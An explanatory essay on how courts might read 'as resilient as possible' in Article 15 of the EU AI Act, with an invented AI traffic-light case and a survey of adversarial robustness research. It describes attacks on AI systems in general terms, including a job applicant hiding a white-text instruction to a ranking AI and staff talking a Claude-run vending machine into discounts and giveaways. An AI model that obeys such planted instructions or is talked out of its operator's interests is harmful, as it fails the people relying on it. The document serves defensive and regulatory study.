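# What courts and regulators could mean by "as resilient as possible" for AI

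## The legal text, the technical terms and an example

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, requires transparency for others, and sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that requires an outside inspection under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control or the operation of critical infrastructure. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or company that develops a system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name.

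Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and "resilient" against people who try to manipulate them. It gives no number and does not define "possible". Engineers can make an AI system harder to fool, but they cannot yet make one that nobody can fool, so someone will have to decide how much weakness the law tolerates. Laws on machinery, pollution, medical devices and workplaces contain similar phrases, and courts and regulators have interpreted them differently, especially on whether to take cost into account.

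### The wording of Article 15

Paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets the general rule that high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle.

Under paragraph 4, which covers robustness, systems "shall be as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise in the system or its surroundings, especially through contact with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, and may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan.

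Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It does not include the words "as possible", and lawyers can argue either way about whether the phrase in paragraph 4 extends to attacks. Paragraph 5 instead lists the threats that the provider's measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control: attacks on the training data (data poisoning), attacks on ready-made components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself.

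Other articles of the Act also specify how much effort is required, but hardly ever in the same words. The table draws on the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026.

| Provision | Words | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | "appropriate level" | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
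| Article 15(4) | "as resilient as possible" | errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Article 15(4) | "as far as possible" | feedback loops: the risk that biased outputs become the inputs of a system that keeps learning |
| Article 15(5) | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | technical solutions for cybersecurity |
| Article 9(5)(a) | "in as far as technically feasible" | removing or reducing risks through design |
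| Article 10(3) | "to the best extent possible" | keeping data sets complete and free of errors |
| Article 14(3)(a) | "when technically feasible" | building human oversight into the system |
| Article 8(1) | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | all of these requirements |

A lawyer can draw opposite conclusions from this variety. If the drafters chose each phrase with care, "technically feasible" in Article 9 excludes cost, and "possible" in Article 15 must mean something else, perhaps allowing cost to be considered. If they did not, the phrases are loose synonyms and the difference matters little. Article 8(1) complicates both views because it applies to all the requirements. Providers must take into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, meaning the level of technical development that a law uses as its standard. Laws differ on whether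 that level is common practice, the best practice or the latest science. The AI Act doesn't define it, though "generally acknowledged" is hard to apply to a technique that only one laboratory has reported.

Article 9, on risk management, adds two limits. It covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all required measures, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

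Under Article 9(8), providers must test each high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. Under Article 13(3), the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the customer can expect. Every high-risk system will therefore have a stated level, but there is no rule on which level is good enough. Article 15(2) only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal study of provisions that scholars had mostly overlooked, treats both concepts as resilience against disruptions of performance and identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on each.

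### Who applies these words, and from when

The provider is the first to interpret Article 15. Before placing a system on the market, it carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, and draws up technical documentation to support this. For most of the purposes in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider does this alone. For some biometric systems, and usually for AI in regulated products, the work is also checked by a notified body, an inspection and certification organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

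Once a system is in use, a market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products, can demand the documentation, examine the system, and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. A provider that contests such an order goes to a national court, and so does an injured person who wants compensation. The national court can refer a question about the meaning of Article 15 to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the EU Court), and a court of last instance generally has to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), guidelines are not binding and only the EU Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU Court would normally answer the question in general terms, and the national court would then apply that answer to decide whether the particular system complies.

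The myctrl.tools compliance guide *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the penalty for a breach as €15 million or 3% of global turnover. The fine is capped at the higher of these amounts for a large company and at the lower for a small or medium-sized firm. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendment extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business thresholds.

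That amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the application of Article 15. The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also lists the new dates. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period that systems already on the market can use under Article 111(2).

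The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 15, which matches the earlier version word for word in Osborne Clarke's copy. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only gained time, which is about right for Article 15.

Article 15 will not apply directly to AI in machinery, such as an AI-controlled factory robot. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, but only a few of its articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Recital 42, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, justifies the move by the "specific nature" of the sector. The Commission must instead write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through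 delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which should apply by 2 August 2028. Whether the words "as resilient as possible" will be included depends on how the Commission drafts those acts.

The rules for products that stay in Section A are less uncertain. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where a sector's own law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

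The European Commission still seems to have issued no guidelines on Article 15. Its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 explain only which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the compliance obligations was yet to follow.

### How the EU Court interprets a law

The EU Court begins with the ordinary meaning of the words. The EU has 24 official languages and all versions of a regulation are equally authentic, so the English phrase "as resilient as possible" has no priority over the French or Polish wording. The Court gives little weight to a nuance found in only one version, and where the versions diverge it considers the purpose and general scheme of the law.

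It then reads the provision in the context of the neighbouring paragraphs, the rest of the Act and related legislation. Here a court could use the different phrases in the table above and the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Osborne Clarke's note on Article 15 refers to recital 19 of the Omnibus, so a court would also have to look beyond the original Act.

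The Court next considers the Act's purposes, which conflict here. Article 1 commits the Act to "a high level of protection of health, safety" and fundamental rights, but also to the internal market and innovation. A victim's lawyer will cite the protective aims, and a provider's lawyer will cite the market and innovation. The Court may also look at the drafting history, meaning the Commission's proposal and the changes Parliament and the Council made to it. It generally uses such material to support a reading it has reached by other means.

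Two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, also bear on how Article 15(4) is read. Proportionality means that a burden may not go beyond what its aim requires, which favours a reading that takes cost into account. *Effet utile* means that a court prefers the reading that gives a provision practical effect, which weighs against any reading so soft that a provider could comply merely by declaring that it had done what it could. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses the same method to interpret a neighbouring text on who inside a company manages the risks of general-purpose AI. It considers wording, context and purpose, then turns to these two principles.

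### Duties of result and duties of effort

Lawyers in France and elsewhere in continental Europe distinguish between a duty of result and a duty of effort. A person under a duty of result breaches it if the required outcome does not occur, whatever they did to achieve it. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon has this kind of duty. A person under a duty of effort complies by taking the required measures, even if the outcome does not occur. For example, a surgeon normally owes the patient careful treatment but not a cure.

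The Omnibus shows lawmakers moving between the two kinds of duty. Recital 8 describes the old Article 4 as requiring providers, and the organisations that use their systems, to "ensure" that staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls this a softening from a duty of result to a duty of effort, since an authority will now assess the measures rather than the level of knowledge. That slightly overstates the change, because the old article already included the qualification "to their best extent", but the duty has clearly moved in that direction.

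The same regulation also contains a duty of effort against manipulation that is far more explicit than anything in Article 15. It prohibits AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that use, and also a general image generator if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Under recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's text, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment includes foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. A provider can comply with that rule even if someone occasionally gets past the filter, as long as it also corrects misuse that it observes or that others report.

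Article 15 mixes duties of result with duties of effort. In paragraph 5, "shall be resilient" describes a state of the system, and if the sentence stood alone, a single successful attack might be enough to prove a breach. The next sentence requires technical solutions to be "appropriate", which reads like a duty of effort. In paragraph 4, the provider seems to owe a result whose level depends on what is possible. On that reading, a provider is in breach if a better design was possible, however hard it worked, but complies if it reached the limit of the possible, even if the system still fails now and then.

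### The vocabulary of attacks

A dispute about that limit will depend on test results, which security researchers describe with a few technical terms. A spam filter can illustrate these terms.

*Adversarial robustness* is how well an AI system keeps working correctly when someone chooses inputs or data to make it fail. A spam filter is robust to the extent that it still catches fraudulent messages after senders reword them to get past it. This differs from everyday accuracy, because a filter may stop 99.9% of the usual junk and still let through most of what one determined sender writes.

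A *threat model* describes what an attacker knows, can change and wants. For the filter, it might be that the sender does not know the filter's code, can change the text of the message but not the address it comes from, and wants the message to reach one particular inbox.

The *attack surface* is every point where an attacker can influence the system: its inputs, its training data, its tools and the software connected to it. The filter's attack surface includes incoming messages. If the filter learns from users' clicks, it also includes the "not spam" button, because an attacker can open a hundred accounts and press the button in each.

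An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. For example, if the operator adds a check for suspicious words, a sender who learns of the check can put the words in a picture instead. Tests that leave out adaptive attacks only measure a defence against attackers who haven't adapted to it, so they tend to overstate how well it works.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated threat model. If 30 out of 1,000 fraudulent messages reach the inbox, the rate is 3%.

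A robustness figure such as that 3% can't be interpreted without the threat model, because two honest testers who assume different threat models could report very different figures for the same filter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* = 3%, a sender who may send only one message has a 3% chance of success, while a sender who may send twenty different versions and needs only one to arrive has a chance of 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

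### A pedestrian crossing

The competing readings of "possible" are easier to compare on a single case. The one below is invented, including its numbers.

A company sells a city a camera-based AI system that controls the traffic lights at pedestrian crossings. The system keeps the light red for cars as long as it detects a person on the crossing or about to step onto it. If someone puts up a certain printed pattern beside the kerb, the system can miss a person standing next to the pattern and give cars a green light too early.

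In the threat model, the attacker can print patterns and put them up near the crossing but cannot touch the camera or the software. The attacker knows which defence the system has and wants the system to miss a pedestrian. Each pedestrian who passes the pattern counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the system fails to detect that person. Without any defence, 20% of attempts succeed. The provider knows of three defences.

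| Option | Attack success rate | Cost per year | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% | none | |
| Defence A | 8% | €1 million | |
| Defence B, instead of A | 5% | €10 million | more needless stops for traffic |
| Defence C | 3% | unknown | reported only in a research paper |

Defence A removes 12 percentage points of risk for €1 million, or roughly €83,000 a point. Replacing A with B removes another 3 points for an extra €9 million, or €3 million a point, 36 times as much. B also stops cars when nobody is there, so drivers lose time and some brake hard. These false detections make the system less accurate, which is a concern for the provider under Article 15(1). The 3% figure for C comes from the paper's own tests, and nobody has built C into a working crossing.

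Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidelines list AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights in response as a high-risk use under Annex III. The use counts as high-risk only if the user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the EU law on protecting essential services. The Commission also takes into account any backup system that could prevent the harm. The example therefore assumes that the city's road authority is a critical entity and that nothing else would stop the cars if the AI missed someone. A human operator in the control room would not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

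If the provider places the system on the market on or after 2 December 2027, the provider will carry out its own assessment of the crossing, without a notified body, and will have to state in the instructions for use how robust the crossing is. If it had installed defence A, it would have to argue that 8% was the best possible, even though B was on sale and C had been published.

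## Whether the phrase covers attacks, and whether it raises or lowers the duty

The provider of the crossing would have to defend its 8% as the best possible only if "as resilient as possible" applies to a printed pattern. The phrase appears in paragraph 4 of Article 15, which covers errors and faults, while paragraph 5 covers attacks. Whether this distinction helps a provider depends on whether "as resilient as possible" demands more or less than plain "resilient", which is also disputed.

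### The argument that attacks fall outside the phrase

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies.
2. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities.
3. Only paragraph 4 contains the words "as resilient as possible".
4. When lawmakers qualify one of two neighbouring duties and not the other, they mean the duties to differ.
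5. An attack is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency.
6. Therefore the law does not require a system to be as resilient as possible against attacks, and some other standard applies.

Anyone can check the first three steps against the text. The fourth is a presumption that courts often make but sometimes drop. The argument depends most on the fifth, which the Act does not state. Without it, an attack could fall under both paragraphs.

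In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck accept the division, assigning unintentional causes to paragraph 4 and attacks to paragraph 5. Recital 75, on robustness, supports them, since its examples are "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations", while malicious third parties appear in recital 76, on cybersecurity. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, the robustness recital also mentioned "malicious actions", although a separate recital already dealt with cybersecurity. Lawmakers removed those words during the negotiations. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 15 also separates errors from cybersecurity.

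The main objection is that paragraph 4 covers errors that arise "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" and does not require those persons to mean well. A camera that fails to detect a pedestrian has made an error, whoever caused it. The same event can fall under both paragraph 4, which describes what goes wrong, and paragraph 5, which describes who is behind it.

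Recital 27 slightly supports this objection. It summarises ethical principles that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, and it includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues read the recital as a call for adversarial robustness. If robustness covers attacks there, it could also cover them in paragraph 4, which deals with robustness. But even recital 27 mentions "problems" separately from such attempts, and it sets no level for either.

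In engineering terms, the line is less sharp than the argument suggests. Suppose a shop near the crossing puts up a poster that happens to resemble the attacker's pattern. This is not an attack, so paragraph 4 applies and the system must be as resilient as possible to the poster. If a vandal puts up the same print, paragraph 5 applies instead. The same camera and model handle both cases, and a defence against the vandal will usually help with the poster too. But the tests would differ. A provider considering only paragraph 4 could test on ordinary street scenes, where such a pattern almost never appears, and never search for the images that fool the system most reliably.

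### Manipulation by people who are allowed to use the system

Paragraph 5 also has a gap, because it protects against "unauthorised third parties" and some people who manipulate AI systems are authorised to use them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The customers were supposed to talk to the machine, so nobody had to break in. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, but people can manipulate high-risk systems in similar ways.

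If an AI system ranks job applicants, a stranger who breaks into the provider's servers and alters the training data is plainly an unauthorised third party. An applicant who hides an instruction to the AI in white text on a white page is also a third party, but may not be unauthorised, because the employer invited the application. A recruiter who keeps rewording a friend's file until the score goes up is an authorised user and probably not a third party.

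The Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party". The German text ("unbefugter Dritter") and the French ("tiers non autorisés") contain the same two conditions, so the gap is not an error in the English version. A court could narrow the gap by asking what the person had permission to do. The applicant had permission to submit a CV but not to steer the ranking, and so on that view falls under paragraph 5. This works less well for the recruiter, because whether someone is a "third party" depends on who they are, regardless of what they do.

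Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a robust system to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get round its safeguards. They then quote paragraph 5 without explaining how a user becomes an unauthorised third party. Their reading is a sensible description of what the article ought to achieve, but it goes beyond the wording of paragraph 5.

If paragraph 5 does not cover the recruiter's conduct, paragraph 4 may, since the inflated score is an error arising from interaction with a natural person. Oddly, the system would then have to be "as resilient as possible" against the customer's own staff but only "resilient" against criminals. One could defend this difference on the ground that the provider has more ways to restrain known users, such as limiting what each account may change and logging every edit.

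Article 9, on risk management, also requires the provider to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A recruiter favouring a friend is a highly foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible. The Act therefore addresses manipulation by insiders, but the standard the provider must meet depends on which article the authority or claimant relies on.

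### The view that "as possible" is stricter

On the analysis by Nolte and colleagues, providers have reason to welcome the conclusion that attacks fall outside paragraph 4. They consider "as resilient as possible" a stricter requirement than "resilient". For robustness, they read paragraph 4 as defining the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 to be as much resilience as possible. Paragraph 5 does not require the maximum possible; technical solutions for cybersecurity need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

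They explain the difference by how much the provider controls. A provider can look for faults in its own system and remove them, but an attack also depends on an opponent whose skill, budget and persistence the provider cannot control. It makes sense to require maximum resilience where the provider has the most influence.

This is plausible as policy, but neither Article 15 nor the two recitals on robustness and cybersecurity give it as a reason. It is also only partly true. The provider has no more control over fog, a power cut or a careless user than over a vandal. And although the provider does not control whether anyone uses a printed pattern to exploit a weakness in the model, it chose the model and often trained it.

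### The drafting history

The history of the phrase, however, suggests that it lowers the duty. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the Commission's 2021 proposal beside the amendments that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. (The present paragraphs 4 and 5 were then numbered 3 and 4.) The Commission had written that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" as regards errors, faults and inconsistencies. Parliament's amendment 325 replaced this with a duty to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that systems are "as resilient as possible". The new wording looks like a concession, because it requires only as much resilience as a system can achieve.

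Parliament made similar changes elsewhere on the same day:

| Amendment | Subject | Commission's proposal | Parliament's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | errors and faults | "resilient" | "as resilient as possible" |
| 288 | data sets | "free of errors and complete" | "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible" |
| 278 | quality criteria for data | no limit | as far as "technically feasible" |
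| 301 | instructions for use | "complete" | complete "to the extent possible" |

The last three changes all relieve the provider of an absolute standard it might never meet, such as a large data set with no errors. It would be strange if the same word had the opposite purpose in amendment 325.

In Amendment 269, Parliament replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" in the article on risk management, on the same day that it put "possible" into Article 15. Either it saw a difference between the two expressions and wanted the looser one for resilience, or different people drafted the two articles and nobody compared them. The amendments include no reasons, so either explanation could be right.

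The history also bears on whether the phrase covers attacks. In amendment 328, Parliament edited the sentence about attackers, adding "behaviour" and "outputs" to the things they might try to alter, but left "resilient" as it was. Parliament had both sentences before it and qualified "resilient" in only one, which supports the fourth step of the argument above. However, amendment 327 would have added "malicious manipulation of inputs" to the paragraph on errors and faults, so Parliament did not think that paragraph had to exclude attacks. The final Act omits those words. This may be because legislators wanted to keep attackers out of paragraph 4, or only because paragraph 5 already dealt with data poisoning.

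Parliament probably saw no need to soften the sentence on attackers as well, because the next sentence already did so. The Commission's proposal required cybersecurity solutions to be "appropriate", and Parliament left that requirement unchanged. If so, amendment 325 gave the paragraph on faults a qualification much like the one that the paragraph on attacks had from the start, and plain "resilient" in paragraph 5 is a poor basis for a strict duty of result.

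The final text kept Parliament's phrase, but where Amendment 325 had required measures, the Act requires the systems themselves to be as resilient as possible and adds the measures in a second sentence. This partly reverses the concession, since a provider can no longer rely on its measures alone. In any case, the amendments are evidence only of what Parliament wanted, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also had to agree to the Act.

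### The German and French texts

The German and French versions from the Council of the EU keep the contrast between the paragraphs. In German, systems must be "so widerstandsfähig wie möglich" towards faults and simply "widerstandsfähig" against attackers. The contrast is stronger in French, where systems show "autant de résilience que possible" towards faults but "résistent aux tentatives" of unauthorised third parties, meaning that they withstand the attempts. A crossing that an attacker disables and that recovers within a minute could be called resilient in English, but it would be harder to say in French that it had resisted the attack.

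A victim's lawyer will quote the French for that reason, though the EU Court is unlikely to base a duty of result on one verb in one language. The German slightly helps the provider. It uses the same adjective, "angemessen", for the level that paragraph 1 requires and for the solutions in paragraph 5, as the English does with "appropriate". This suggests that paragraph 5 applies the general standard of paragraph 1 to attacks, just as Nolte and colleagues think paragraph 4 does for faults. This argument is not strong either, because the French uses two different words, "approprié" and "adaptées".

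### When the phrase raises the duty and when it lowers it

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Nolte and colleagues compare paragraph 4 with paragraph 5 of the final Act, while the drafting history shows how paragraph 4 changed from its first draft. Parliament may have softened the duty on faults and still left it stricter than the duty on attacks.

Whether "as possible" raises or lowers the duty also depends on the technology, because "resilient" alone implies some threshold that known defences may or may not meet. Suppose a court held that a crossing is resilient if an attacker's pattern succeeds at most 10% of the time. Defence A, at 8%, would pass, but "as resilient as possible" would raise the duty by requiring the provider to use defence B, at 5%, if B counts as possible. If the threshold were 1%, no known defence would meet it. Plain "resilient" would then keep the system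 off the market, while "as resilient as possible" would lower the duty by letting the provider sell the best system that can be built.

For many ordinary faults, engineers can go well beyond any likely threshold. A second camera and a backup power supply deal with most breakdowns, so "as resilient as possible" requires more than a threshold would. For attacks that nobody can fully prevent, the phrase more likely requires less. Excluding attacks from the phrase would therefore spare providers a demanding standard only if paragraph 5 is as lenient as its second sentence suggests.

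Proportionality further reduces the difference between the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes calibrating both requirements to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. A court that took this approach would ask much the same questions under either paragraph.

The two readings would still differ on whether a system that is as resilient as possible can be unlawful. Such a system always complies, however weak it is, if paragraph 4 defines the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, but it can fall short if paragraph 1 sets a separate minimum.

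### The readings applied to the crossing

The possible answers combine into four readings of what the provider owes when someone puts up the printed pattern.

| Reading | What the provider owes | Defence A, at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase covers attacks, and paragraph 1 sets a separate minimum | an appropriate level, and anything better that is possible | breach if B or C was possible, or if 8% misses the minimum |
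| The phrase covers attacks and defines the appropriate level | the best that is possible, however weak | breach only if B or C was possible |
| The phrase does not cover attacks, and "resilient" is a duty of result | a crossing that the pattern cannot fool | breach, and B and C would fail too |
| The phrase does not cover attacks, and "appropriate" sets the standard | a defence that fits the circumstances and the risks | compliance if 8% is defensible where a miss can kill |

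When the attacker is an outsider, the fourth reading fits the text and its history best. The third would ban every AI system that someone can still fool, even though the Act permits high-risk systems under conditions. But if an employee of the city's road authority puts up the pattern, paragraph 5 may not apply. The first two rows would then apply, and the outcome would depend on whether B or C was "possible".

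## How robust AI systems can be made today

Whether defence B or C was "possible" for the crossing is partly an engineering question, and the answer depends on the kind of system and the threat model. Researchers can compare image classifiers on a public benchmark, and they can prove that no attack limited to very small changes to an image will succeed. For language models, they mostly have attack success rates, which can rise from 1% to over 95% when a stronger attacker runs the test.

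*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a robustness claim must specify both the threats and the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. For the crossing, that aspect is the share of pedestrians the system detects, so a figure for needless stops is no substitute.

### Robust accuracy of image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "ship". To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. In the most common threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change every number by at most ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right whatever the attacker does within that limit:

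robust accuracy = share of test images (*x*, *y*) with *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ whose largest entry is at most ε

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, *f* the classifier and δ the change to the image. For small images, the usual limit on the change is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. People rarely notice changes this small.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so testers run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better attack can only lower it. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's figure when someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows RobustBench's best results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The figures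 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models.

| Model | Limit ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

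The attacks succeed on every image when a model has no defence. Against the best CIFAR-10 model, they still turn about 21% of correct answers into wrong ones (1 − 73.71/93.68). That model's robust accuracy of 73.71% is a large improvement on the 44.04% of a well-known model from 2018, but the newest model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The ImageNet figure may be too high. It comes from a method called MeanSparse, whose CIFAR-10 figure RobustBench cut from 75.28% to 73.10% after a stronger attack. The figure for another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Such corrections are common. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the original figures were over ten percentage points too high.

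The best models are made robust by adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for the permitted changes that do the most harm and train the model on them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on data of varying amount and quality, then fitted curves to the results to estimate the method's limits. The curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data and computing power. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best model, which still tops the leaderboard, took about a billionth as many operations to train.

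People also reached only about 90% in a small test on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A regulator who demanded 100% on this benchmark would therefore be requiring the system to give some wrong answers. The 90% limit is a forecast for today's training methods, and a better method could change the cost.

All these figures apply only when each number in the picture changes by no more than the stated limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites studies in which simple rotations and shifts fooled leading models, and another in which changing hue and saturation cut a neural network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. The printed pattern at the crossing also exceeds the limit because it greatly changes a small part of the picture. The benchmark also tests models, while Article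 15 applies to whole systems, a mismatch that Nolte and colleagues point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. For example, a second sensor could make a crossing safer without improving the model's score.

### Certified robustness

With certified robustness, the provider has a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. A widely used method is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. It works as follows:

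1. Add random noise to every number in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy copy and record the class.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

Let *p*A be the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and *p*B the highest probability for any other class. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

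Suppose an attacker changes the image by a total length *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies now form the same bell-shaped cloud around a slightly different centre. If *r* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the votes can't shift far. They shift most when the classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. In that worst case, the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ) and its rival rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ). Since Φ always increases, the winner stays ahead as long as

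Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ > Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ

Solving for *r* gives the guaranteed radius:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

If σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No attacker, whatever their skill or computing power, can alter the answer with a change to the input shorter than that, a guarantee that no amount of testing could establish.

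A radius of 0.64 is small, however. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3/255 within that radius. A pattern that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 numbers by half the range has a length of about 17, or 27 times the radius, so the guarantee would not cover the printed pattern at the crossing.

The proof also shows only that an answer is stable, even if the majority vote is wrong. The provider has to estimate *p*A and *p*B from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is mistaken. More noise widens the radius for given probabilities but makes the pictures harder to classify. The votes also take computing time. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, using 1,000 noisy copies of each picture requires 30,000 runs of the classifier every second. On ImageNet, Cohen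 and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

Other methods can produce proofs for the threat model in the table above. One model on RobustBench classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks in tests lowered its accuracy to 32.64%, and its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, so the proof captures nearly all of its robustness. A provider must choose between a tested accuracy of 73.71%, which new attacks may lower, and a much lower proven accuracy that no attack within the threat model can reduce.

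### Impossibility and hardness results

Mathematicians have proved that in some settings every classifier is easy to fool. Suppose an input consists of *n* independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. Then at least half of all inputs lie within about 2.33*s* of an error, whatever the classifier's design. With 3,072 numbers, a typical input has a length of about 55*s*, so a change of roughly 4% is enough to cause an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases the distance to about 4.75*s*.

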